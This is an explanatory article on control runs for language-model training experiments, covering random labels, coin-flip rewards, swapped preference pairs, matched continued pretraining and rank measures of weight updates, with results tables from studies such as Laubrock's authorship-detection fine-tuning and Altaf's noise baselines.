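# Training without the target signal as a baseline: random labels, random rewards and matched continued pretraining

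## What a control without the target signal is, and what it has to match

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the hundreds of millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of this adjustment happens during pretraining on enormous amounts of text. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Each of these later stages has a target signal, which is the information the developers want the model to learn, such as correct labels, real human preferences or rewards for correct answers.

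Comparing a model before and after a training stage mixes what the signal taught with what any training of that length would have done. Nearly every optimizer step, a small adjustment of the weights computed from one batch of data, moves the weights whether or not the data hold anything worth learning. Training also accustoms the model to the prompts, answer format and typical text length of the training set. More careful measurement of the before-and-after difference cannot separate these effects from those of the signal. Separating them takes a second training run, the control, which keeps the optimization of the real run but leaves out the signal. Whatever the real run changed and the control did not is a candidate for what the signal taught, provided that the two runs were alike in everything else, which is the main difficulty.

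### Four kinds of further training

Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of data. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as training on prompts paired with example answers to raise the probability of each answer given its prompt. Instruction tuning is SFT on requests and suitable replies.

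Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer people preferred. An older method trains a separate reward model on these pairs, then uses it to train the language model with reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning.

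Continued pretraining trains a model further to predict the next token of plain text. In one experiment, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 2.9% to 20.5%.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024). The model writes its own answers to a prompt, a program checks each answer, and correct ones earn a reward. Each sampled answer is a rollout. The algorithm in most of the experiments on random rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath*. It samples a group of G answers to one prompt and scores each against the others:

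$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and Â_i is its advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative one. If four answers in a group of eight are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. GRPO also uses clipping, which stops a sampled token from gaining further once its probability has moved a set proportion from its old value.

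### A ladder of baselines

A researcher can compare a measured change against five baselines, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. A baseline is stronger the more it shares with the real run.

The control that takes the least compute is to measure the same model twice, without any training. Benchmark scores can differ between the two runs even if the model always picks its most probable token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran unchanged models under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. In 16-bit arithmetic, the sum of several numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change a token early in a long solution and therefore the rest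 of it. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on that test disappeared. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation was only about one point even in 16-bit arithmetic, so the size of this baseline depends heavily on the benchmark.

Measurements of a model's internals can be even less reliable. Many studies use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) into a long list of features, each of which ideally stands for something a person can recognise. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. A feature that seems new in a fine-tuned model may therefore be one that a second autoencoder would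 have found in the original model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that fail to recur matter little individually to the model's predictions, and that the low-dimensional spaces behind them do recur. But a study that counts individual features first needs to measure how much they differ between autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds.

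Another control replaces the weight update, which is the change in the weights over a training stage, with random noise of the same overall size in each matrix. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, did this for the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into its instruction-following version. The noise cut the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, while the real update produces a working assistant that scores 64.5% with its own prompt format. The effective rank of a weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, changed by only 0.5% under the noise and 0.13% under the real update. Because effective rank stays nearly constant even when noise wrecks the model, its constancy cannot be a sign that post-training is superficial, although earlier work had read it that way.

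A noise control rules out explanations that depend only on how far the weights moved. But it is an easy baseline to beat, because anything produced by training looks unlike noise. Altaf also measured the difference between two released OLMo 2 checkpoints that turned out not to share a starting point. By one standard measure, that difference was about as far from noise as a real fine-tuning update is.

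A content-free control is a full training run with the same optimization as the real run, but its labels, rewards or text carry no information about the target. Examples are random labels for classification, coin-flip rewards for reinforcement learning, preference pairs with a random half swapped for DPO, and text in scrambled word order for language modelling. If the control produces the same change as the real run, the signal was not needed for that change. If it does not, the training steps, the optimizer and exposure to the training material are not enough to explain the change. Only the signal has to be content-free, so a run with coin-flip rewards can still use real mathematics problems as prompts.

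A target-free control trains on meaningful data that lack the target. It addresses the objection that any meaningful data would have had the same effect, which a control using scrambled text does not. *DeepSeekMath* used a target-free control to test whether training on computer code helps with mathematics, training one copy of a 1.3-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens of code and another on 400 billion tokens of general text. When the models could write Python programs to solve GSM8K problems, the score rose from 2.7% to 12.4% after code and to 3.3% after general text. Additional training on general text therefore accounts for almost none of the gain seen with code.

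The closest comparison to the real run is a second seed of it, with the same signal and settings but new random draws. This run keeps the target signal, so it is not a control, but it is needed to interpret one. Two real runs differ from each other, and a gap between the real run and a control means little unless it is larger than that difference. A control also should not be expected to match the real run more closely than a second real run does. Altaf repeated most of his fine-tunes once, with a new data sample as well as a new seed, and acknowledges that two seeds give only a rough bound on the variation.

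The order of these controls is approximate, because a target-free control is not closer to the real run in every respect. A coin-flip run uses the same prompts as the real run, whereas Wikipedia text used as a control for instruction tuning shares neither its prompts nor its format.

### Which rewards carry no information

A random reward ignores both the prompt and the answer. It is one kind of spurious reward, which is any reward with little, no or negative relation to correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds side by side, and not all of them amount to "training without a signal".

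The format reward goes to any answer that contains a non-empty box, the notation mathematics models use to present a final result, whatever is in the box. The reward doesn't depend on whether the mathematics is correct, but it can still raise the test score. The system prompt for the Qwen2.5-Math models includes an instruction to box the final answer, so the reward trains the model to follow that instruction. A grading program that looks for a boxed answer will then mark more answers right once the model reliably supplies one.

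The wrong-label reward carries even more information about the target. Shao and colleagues let the model answer each training problem 64 times, took the most common answer as the label, kept only the problems where that label was wrong, and then rewarded answers that matched it. They suggest two ways this could still teach the model. First, many wrong labels are close to the correct answer, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. Second, an answer can match a label only if the grading program can extract it, so the reward also favors correctly formatted answers. More generally, a reward that reliably goes to wrong answers carries information about correctness because it identifies answers that are wrong.

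Coin flips have none of these leaks. In the main experiment of Shao and colleagues each answer earned a reward with probability one half, regardless of what it said. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give the formal version. Let R be the reward at some step, C the correctness of the answer, X the prompt and H everything that has happened in training so far. If R comes from a coin independent of prompt, answer and history, then

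$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

where I is mutual information: knowing the reward tells one nothing about whether the answer was right. They also prove something easier to picture. Imagine two training runs that use the same random draws but have different answer keys. Nothing in either run consults the key, so the runs agree at every step, and the final model would have been the same if the key had been nonsense.

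A random-reward run excludes the target signal only if the correct answers influence no part of the procedure, including when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. A team that trains ten runs with coin-flip rewards and reports the one with the best test score has used the correct answers to choose it. Even without such selection, only the rewards are guaranteed to carry no information about the task. A prompt that poses a mathematics problem and asks for worked steps still indicates what kind of task it is, and the model may use that information. Training with uninformative rewards can therefore change a model a good deal, and even improve it. Coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

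### What has to match

Matching means holding chosen quantities equal between the real run and the control. The main candidates are the number of training tokens and optimizer steps, the learning rate (which scales each step), the prompts, the rollouts, the frequency of rewards, and the size of the weight update. No control matches all of them, because matching one quantity can make another differ.

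Suppose a researcher wants to use training on Python code as a control for instruction tuning, and each optimizer step uses 16 texts. The instruction examples are about 200 tokens long, and the Python files are about 500.

| Run | Tokens per step | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 3,200 | 1,500 | 4.8 million |
| Code, tokens matched | 8,000 | 600 | 4.8 million |
| Code, steps matched | 8,000 | 1,500 | 12 million |

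With sixteen files in a batch, the code run either makes fewer than half as many steps as the instruction run or reads two and a half times as much text. Putting six or seven files in a batch would match both totals, but each step would average over fewer texts and so be noisier. In Altaf's experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the instruction run took 1,840 steps and the code run took 680 when tokens were equal, and matching the steps required 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens. The instruction update had a size of 10.4 (the square root of the summed squares of all the weight changes), compared with 6.3 for the token-matched code update and 10.1 for the step-matched one. On his other model, too, matching steps came close to matching update size, and matching tokens did not. Under either kind of matching, the runs still differed in their loss, which was computed only on the answers in instruction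 tuning and on every token in the control runs.

The choice of prompts matters in a control because the same random reward can have different effects on different prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the prompts were a hundred mathematics problems. With ten thousand varied chat prompts, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

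Reward frequency is harder to match, because in GRPO it affects how often the weights change. A group of answers to the same prompt contributes nothing if all its rewards are equal. With eight answers per prompt and rewards assigned by a fair coin, this happens less than 1% of the time, but if each answer has a 90% chance of reward, it happens in about 43% of groups. Matching the average reward is not enough either. If a model trained on the real reward always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its average reward is 50% but its weights don't change, whereas a fair coin gives the same average and changes the weights with almost every group. The groups that do change the weights also differ in how strongly they do so. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on prompts that the model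 nearly always or nearly never gets right.

One way to match reward frequency exactly is to give the control the real run's rewards. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) does this with two copies of one small model. One copy earns rewards by its answers in a simple game, and the other receives the same rewards in the same order regardless of its answers. But in reinforcement learning a model generates its own training data, so once the rewards push the two copies apart, they train on different rollouts. Schulz's second experiment therefore fixes the answers in advance. Both copies train on identical answers and get the same number of rewards in each update, so they differ only in the link between answer and reward. However, neither copy explores any more, and exploration is a large part of reinforcement learning.

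A control whose weights moved less may fail to reproduce an effect only because it trained more weakly, which is a reason to match the size of the weight update. But that size is partly a result of training. If a consistent signal pushes the weights steadily in one direction and a random one pushes them back and forth, the extra distance is part of the signal's effect, and making the control move as far would hide it. Matching tokens, steps, prompts and learning rate does not carry this risk, because researchers set them before training. For update size and rollouts, it is safer to report one comparison with matching and one without.

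### The score and the internal change

A control can reproduce a real run's score without reproducing its internal change, and vice versa. The score is the model's performance on some test. The internal change is any measured difference between the model before and after the training stage, whether in weights, activations, features or circuits (groups of components that carry out one job together).

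After DPO on real preferences, Altaf's model favoured the preferred answer in 65% of held-out pairs. A control trained with half the pairs swapped did so in 51%, which is chance. The two weight updates had the same size and almost the same shape, so the shape cannot be what makes the model favour preferred answers. Without the control, someone could easily have attributed that shape to learning human preferences.

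In the opposite case, the control reaches the same score as the run with the target signal. The coin-flip result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes close, which shows that most of that gain did not require correct rewards. It does not show that the two runs changed the model in the same way. Scores can rise because the model reasons better, presents its answers more legibly, or has begun to recall test questions from its pretraining data (contamination). Only measurements inside both models could determine whether the runs had the same effect.

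A control can reproduce some aspects of the internal change and not others. When Altaf compared the directions of the updates, including their signs, two runs on real preferences agreed with each other more than the real run agreed with the swapped control, although the real run and the control were nearly indistinguishable by measures of shape. Supporting a claim that reasoning training built some feature or circuit therefore requires measuring that same feature or circuit in a control run, not just scoring the control on a benchmark.

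## Fine-tuning on random labels

The simplest content-free control keeps the training inputs and replaces their labels with random ones. Researchers tried this on image classifiers and on probes of language models well before they used it to study post-training. Those early experiments show that the results depend heavily on what the randomization destroys.

### Random labels for image classifiers and for probes

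In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced the true labels in a standard image dataset with random ones and trained several standard networks on the result. The networks reached zero training error but did no better than chance on new images, because the training labels had nothing to do with the test labels. Convolutional networks reached zero training error even when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels.

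In the experiment, training error on random labels fell almost to zero, so low training error is no evidence that a network has learned anything that carries over to new cases. This result counts against the classical explanation of why networks do well on unseen data, which is that a network can express only fairly simple functions, so one that fits its training data has probably found a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that such a limit should have kept the training error on random labels high.

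A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe may do well because the activations hold that property or because it learned the task from its own training examples. To help distinguish these explanations, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task. In the control version of part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing the words' tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy.

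Zhang and colleagues drew a random label for each image separately, so there was no rule to find. Hewitt and Liang instead drew one random tag for each word and used it wherever that word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags and apply them to new sentences containing the same words.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that this makes the control too unlike the real task. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best solver is therefore a pure memorizer that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that worked through prompting scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That would have made it the least selective probe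 in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The control task assumes that activations cannot hold information about a random assignment, but activations usually identify the word, and a probe then needs only a lookup table from words to tags.

More recent controls test for a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state from a chain of written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers patch it into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control,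 by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Why random labels change a pretrained network more

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, measured what random labels do to a network's internals. They used a small image network with four convolutional blocks and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes numbered 0 to 9, and ran everything with five seeds. To vary the randomness in steps, they added a random number to each class number and wrapped around after 9:

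$$y_d = (y + Y) \bmod 10, \qquad Y \text{ uniform on } \{0, 1, \dots, d\}$$

Each original class is spread evenly over d + 1 labels, with correct labels at d = 0 and completely random labels at d = 9. Centered kernel alignment measured internal change by comparing how two versions of a layer arrange the same images relative to one another.

Networks trained from scratch changed less when the labels were more random, especially in the early layers, whereas networks that had first learned CIFAR-10 with correct labels changed more. After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the pretrained network's representations were closer to those it had at initialization than to those it had after pretraining.

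The reversal comes from the different starting points. An untrained network's early layers respond to images more or less arbitrarily. Training on correct labels favors features shared by many images of a class, and learning them changes the early layers considerably. Training on random labels favors no shared features, and the last layer can memorize a modest number of images from the arbitrary responses it already receives. Earlier layers contributed to the memorization only when there were more images to memorize.

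A pretrained network already has the shared features, so it needs little change to fit correct labels for more images of the same kind. Random labels require different answers for images that the network represents similarly, so training has to undo the features that make those representations similar. Goerttler and Obermayer call this unlearning.

The early layers are unlikely to change under random labels just because those labels contradict the network's predictions and so cause larger errors and larger updates. Another condition shifted all class numbers by the same amount, so that, for instance, every cat became a deer and every deer a dog. A shifted label always contradicts the original one, whereas a random label agrees with it one time in ten, yet the early layers changed much less with shifted labels than with random ones. Shifting keeps the classes intact, so the network can reuse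 its features and only has to rename its outputs.

If the pattern in this small image classifier also holds for pretrained language models, fine-tuning on random labels could change a model's internals more than fine-tuning on the real labels does. The size of the change would then be a poor measure of how much the model learned.

### Random symbols and random words

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023), Wei, Hou and colleagues tried to strengthen this ability by fine-tuning models on prompts with arbitrary symbols in place of the usual labels. Positive film reviews might be labelled "foo" and negative ones "bar", so the model has to work out the task from the examples. The researchers took prompts from 22 data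 sets and fine-tuned four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, which was already instruction-tuned.

The symbols in this method are arbitrary but consistent, so all positive reviews in a prompt carry the same one. For the control, Wei and colleagues drew a new symbol for every example, so the symbols had no relationship to the reviews. They ran this control on every model except the largest, which has 540 billion weights. On tests that used symbols as labels, models tuned on inconsistent symbols did no better than untuned models and always did worse than models tuned on consistent ones. Exposure to the prompt format and to odd labels was therefore not enough to improve performance on these tests.

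On tests with ordinary labels, such as "positive", models tuned on the inconsistent symbols scored lower than the untuned models. When a control harms the model, it widens the gap to the real run and can make the signal look more useful than it is. Another control in the same study avoids this problem by leaving out the target signal and continuing the models' earlier instruction tuning for as many steps as the symbol tuning took. On tests with symbols as labels and a written instruction, the 62-billion-weight Flan-PaLM averaged 57.0% accuracy before further tuning, 59.9% after more instruction tuning and 71.4% after symbol tuning. Extra steps of ordinary training thus account for about 3 of the 14 points gained.

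The inconsistent symbols did better than the consistent ones in one case, the smallest model (8 billion weights) on tests with ordinary labels. Symbol tuning lowered its score by 6 to 7 points, and the random version lowered it by less. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat every label as arbitrary, even when the label's meaning would have helped.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, randomized the explanations in the training data rather than the labels. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations on five-point scales, either on the ratings alone or on ratings with written explanations. Explanations improved the model's ratings. In one comparison, on 500 conversations rated by experts, they reduced the mean squared error for how natural the replies sounded from 0.0175 to 0.0117. Training with explanations also uses many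 more tokens, so the team replaced the explanations with random words to test whether the extra tokens caused the improvement.

Training with real explanations worked best. Words drawn at random from those explanations worked less well but still beat training on ratings alone. Random dictionary words gave little benefit, and on several data sets they matched ratings alone or did slightly worse.

Shah and colleagues suggest that random words act as noise that keeps the model from overfitting. This does not explain why dictionary words, the only strictly content-free control, reproduced little of the gain even though they are at least as noisy. A simpler reading is that words like "repetitive" or "robotic" indicate what matters in a conversation even in random order. In one version, the words came only from explanations of the same rating, so they also carried information about the label, and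 this version beat the one that pooled words across all ratings.

### Laubrock's training study

The most informative experiment of this kind on a language model measures both its answers and its activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Before fine-tuning, the model answers at about chance level, but a probe on its activations separates the two kinds of text well. The model therefore already has the information, and fine-tuning can teach it to use that information in its answers.

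Every run contained the same 20,000 conversations, a sample of the data from the model's original supervised fine-tuning. One condition added nothing to them. The other four each added 1,994 judgments of short news texts. The human texts came from an Austrian newspaper, and two other language models wrote the AI texts on the same topics. The four conditions differed in the labels:

- correct labels
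- random labels
- labels that followed a stereotype, in which the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts counted as "AI", so that the labels agreed with the truth half the time
- yes-or-no labels for an unrelated question about the topic of the text

Each condition was run with three seeds, and each run made one pass over the data. Training used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and learn a small correction to them.

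Laubrock scored the answers with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

AUC is the probability that the model gives a stronger "AI" answer to a randomly chosen AI text than to a randomly chosen human text, and z converts that probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, a d′ of 1 means the model orders about 76% of such pairs correctly, and a negative d′ means it gets more pairs wrong than right. The tests used another 400 news items from the same source as the training texts and three sets of texts from other sources.

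| Judgments added to training | Further news items | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formality labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on fewer than 2,000 correct labels made the model good at judging news and fairly good at judging textbook summaries, which it had never trained on. After training on random labels, its answers were near chance on every set. Random labels raised the score on the further news items compared with no added training, but training on the unrelated question raised it almost as much.

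To measure the internal change, Laubrock trained a probe for authorship on the base model and tested it on the fine-tuned model, then did the reverse. If both models encode authorship along the same direction in their activations, the probe works equally well on either. The transfer deficit is the loss in d′ when a probe trained on one model is tested on the other, and it indicates how far training has rearranged the encoding of authorship. Each probe read the activations either at the tokens of the text or at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

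Training changed almost nothing at the text tokens, where the deficit was at most 0.02 except for one value of 0.15 after training with correct labels. The deficit was much larger at the answer position. These were the values in the upper third of the layers:

| Judgments added to training | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Correct labels | 2.09 | 1.19 |
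| Random labels | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Formality labels | 0.77 | 0.72 |

After the results of the run with no added judgments are subtracted, random labels reproduce about a third of the internal change on the newspaper articles and about three quarters on the textbook summaries. They reproduce none of the improvement in answers on the newspaper articles and about a tenth on the textbook summaries.

The formality labels contained a rule, and the model partly learned it. On the textbook summaries, where the AI texts really are more formal, its answers were reliably better than after training on random labels. But the model's internals changed no more than they did after training on random labels.

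Laubrock used chat messages to test what the correct labels had added. The model trained on correct news labels did worse than chance on these chats. A likely reason is that the traits that mark AI authorship in news mark human authorship in chats. A probe trained on news in the base model also tended to score human-written chats as more AI-like than AI-written ones (d′ = −0.44). If fine-tuning had taught the model to use what this probe detects, the model's answers should agree with the probe's scores on individual chats, including those the probe gets wrong.

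Across the 300 chats, the correlation between the probe's scores and the model's answers was .68 after fine-tuning on correct labels, .34 after formality labels and .04 after random labels. Simple classifiers that used only word or character sequences from the same news correlated less with the answers (.32 and .43), and controlling for either classifier barely weakened the probe's correlation. Fine-tuning on correct labels therefore made the answers follow information about news that the base model already held. However, because the probe comes from the base model, the result does not identify the direction that the fine-tuned model uses.

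A model can therefore change a lot internally while learning almost nothing about the target. The transfer deficit measures the size of the change, and the correlation with the news probe measures what the answers now depend on. Someone who looked only at size would conclude that random labels had much of the effect of correct ones. The same caution applies to probes on RLVR checkpoints.

Labels that carry almost no information about the target can still teach the model which words to answer with. Without authorship judgments in the training data, the model put only 65% to 76% of its probability on the two permitted answers, the German words for "human" and "AI". After training with any of the three kinds of authorship label, it put nearly all of its probability on them. Some of the change at the answer position may therefore reflect only that the model learned to answer with these words.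 The run with the unrelated question could have shown how much of the change comes from practicing any one-word judgment, but Laubrock did not include it in the probe analysis.

The random-label runs also differed from one another, with some leaning toward "AI" and others strongly toward "human". Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, found something similar when comparing image networks trained on true and on random labels, which they summarized as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". A single random-label run is therefore an unreliable baseline, and three is still a small sample.

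### Do random labels force memorization?

A model can fit random labels only by memorizing them one by one, which correct labels do not require. One objection to this control is therefore that it removes the signal but also adds memorization, which causes some of the internal change. The unlearning that Goerttler and Obermayer observed is a side effect of this kind. The same objection can be raised against half-swapped preference pairs.

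Training on random labels also still exposes the network to the inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel and colleagues (2020) trained image networks on randomly labeled pictures and then fine-tuned them on new pictures. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it. Their mathematical analysis shows that the first stage has an effect because it lines up the main directions of variation in the weights with those in the data. A random-label run therefore controls for exposure to the inputs as well as the number of steps, which is usually what a researcher wants from it.

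How much memorization takes place depends on how often the model meets the same label. Zhang and colleagues observed that their networks began to fit the random labels only after several passes over the data, which works because the labels stay the same from one pass to the next. On the first pass, each label is a fresh coin toss as far as the model is concerned. The best it can do is give each answer its overall frequency. With two equally common answers, that means an average loss of

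$$-\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.69$$

per label, and nothing the model remembers about earlier texts can lower it. Memorizing starts to pay on the second pass.

Laubrock's runs made a single pass over the data, so recalling a particular text brought no benefit. Each step still moved the weights toward whatever label came up, which may be why the runs ended with such different leanings. There was no sign of unlearning either, since authorship could be read from the answer position about as well as in the base model when new probes were trained on each fine-tuned model. The chats are the best test because the probes were close to their maximum on the other sets, where small losses would not show. On the chats, d′ was 1.42 in the base model and between 1.32 and 1.45 after fine-tuning.

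The image networks had much more opportunity to unlearn than the model in Laubrock's random-label runs. All their weights could change, every label in the fully random condition was random, and fitting those labels took repeated passes through the training data. In Laubrock's runs, the random judgments made up 9% of the training examples, and the adapters limited how much the model could change.

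The objection is therefore serious for controls that repeat fixed random labels until the model fits them. Drawing new labels on every pass would leave nothing to memorize. In a single pass over random labels, the model mainly learns which answers are permitted and how common each one is. It also learns these in the real run, so a control that includes them is a closer match than one that doesn't.

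## Wikipedia, code, scrambled text and swapped preferences as controls for weight updates

In Laubrock's experiment, random labels rearranged a model's activations while teaching it almost nothing about the task. Studies of weight updates have the same problem, because some measurable properties of an update come from training itself rather than from the target signal. Researchers often report an update's rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it changes a weight matrix. The rank suggests whether the change is small and targeted (low rank) or diffuse (high rank).

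*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that when Llama 2 7B was trained further on code, the weight update needed 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical low-rank adapter has. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) described reinforcement-learning updates as nearly full-rank. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the weights themselves had almost the same effective rank before and after post-training, and concluded that post-training is superficial. Altaf tested these kinds of interpretations by comparing fine-tuning updates with random matrices and with updates from matched control runs.

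### Five measures of rank

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple pieces. Each piece picks out one direction in the input, sends it to one direction in the output, and multiplies it by a strength, the singular value. A matrix with m rows and n columns has at most r = min(m, n) such pieces, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The square of a singular value is the energy of its direction, and the share of the total energy in direction i is

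$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Altaf compares five measures, all of which ignore the overall size of the update:

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.
- The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values.
- The energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy.
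- The participation ratio is 1/Σ pᵢ².
- The stable rank is 1/p₁, the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.

A made-up example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1. Its total energy, the sum of the squared singular values, is 100 + 99 = 199.

| Measure | Calculation | Result out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
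| Threshold count | every value is at least 0.1 | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(4.48) | 88.2 |
| Energy rank | 100 + 80 is the first total above 179.1 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 199² / (10⁴ + 99) | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 199 / 100 | 2.0 |

The threshold count includes all 100 available directions in this matrix, while the stable rank is about two. Both results are correct, because one direction holds half the energy and the other 99 share the rest evenly. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1% to 11% of the largest singular value would reduce the count from 100 to 1.

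Even a matrix of pure noise does not reach the maximum on every measure. For a large matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, the stable rank is close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix. A stable rank of 25% may sound concentrated, but in a square matrix it is what one gets with no structure at all. Rank figures are therefore hard to interpret without the value for noise.

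### Instructions, Wikipedia and code

Altaf fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M without low-rank adapters. For each model, one run used 10,000 instructions with answers. Three control runs used Wikipedia articles, Python files, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each article shuffled. All runs on the same model had the same token budget, about 1.75 million tokens for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2, and each run went through its data three times.

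The Wikipedia and code runs use matched continued pretraining as a target-free control for instruction tuning. The same design works at a much larger scale. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50 billion tokens, 30 billion from rewritten papers and the rest from general web text. One control used the papers' plain text instead, and another used only web text. The plain-text run controls for subject matter, so a difference between it and the main run would be due to the rewriting.

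The next table gives Altaf's results as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The first five columns of numbers are for Qwen and the last is for SmolLM2.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | Energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
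| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled-text update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 | 0.354 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 | 0.140 |

The instruction update on Qwen is 2% below noise by the threshold count, 12% below by effective rank and 78% below by stable rank. Like the made-up spectrum, real updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Biderman and colleagues had also used noise as a comparison, but for the whole weight matrix after fine-tuning rather than the update alone. They saw nothing extraordinary in the matrix's spectrum, and found that adding a little Gaussian noise to the pretrained weights gave a similar one.

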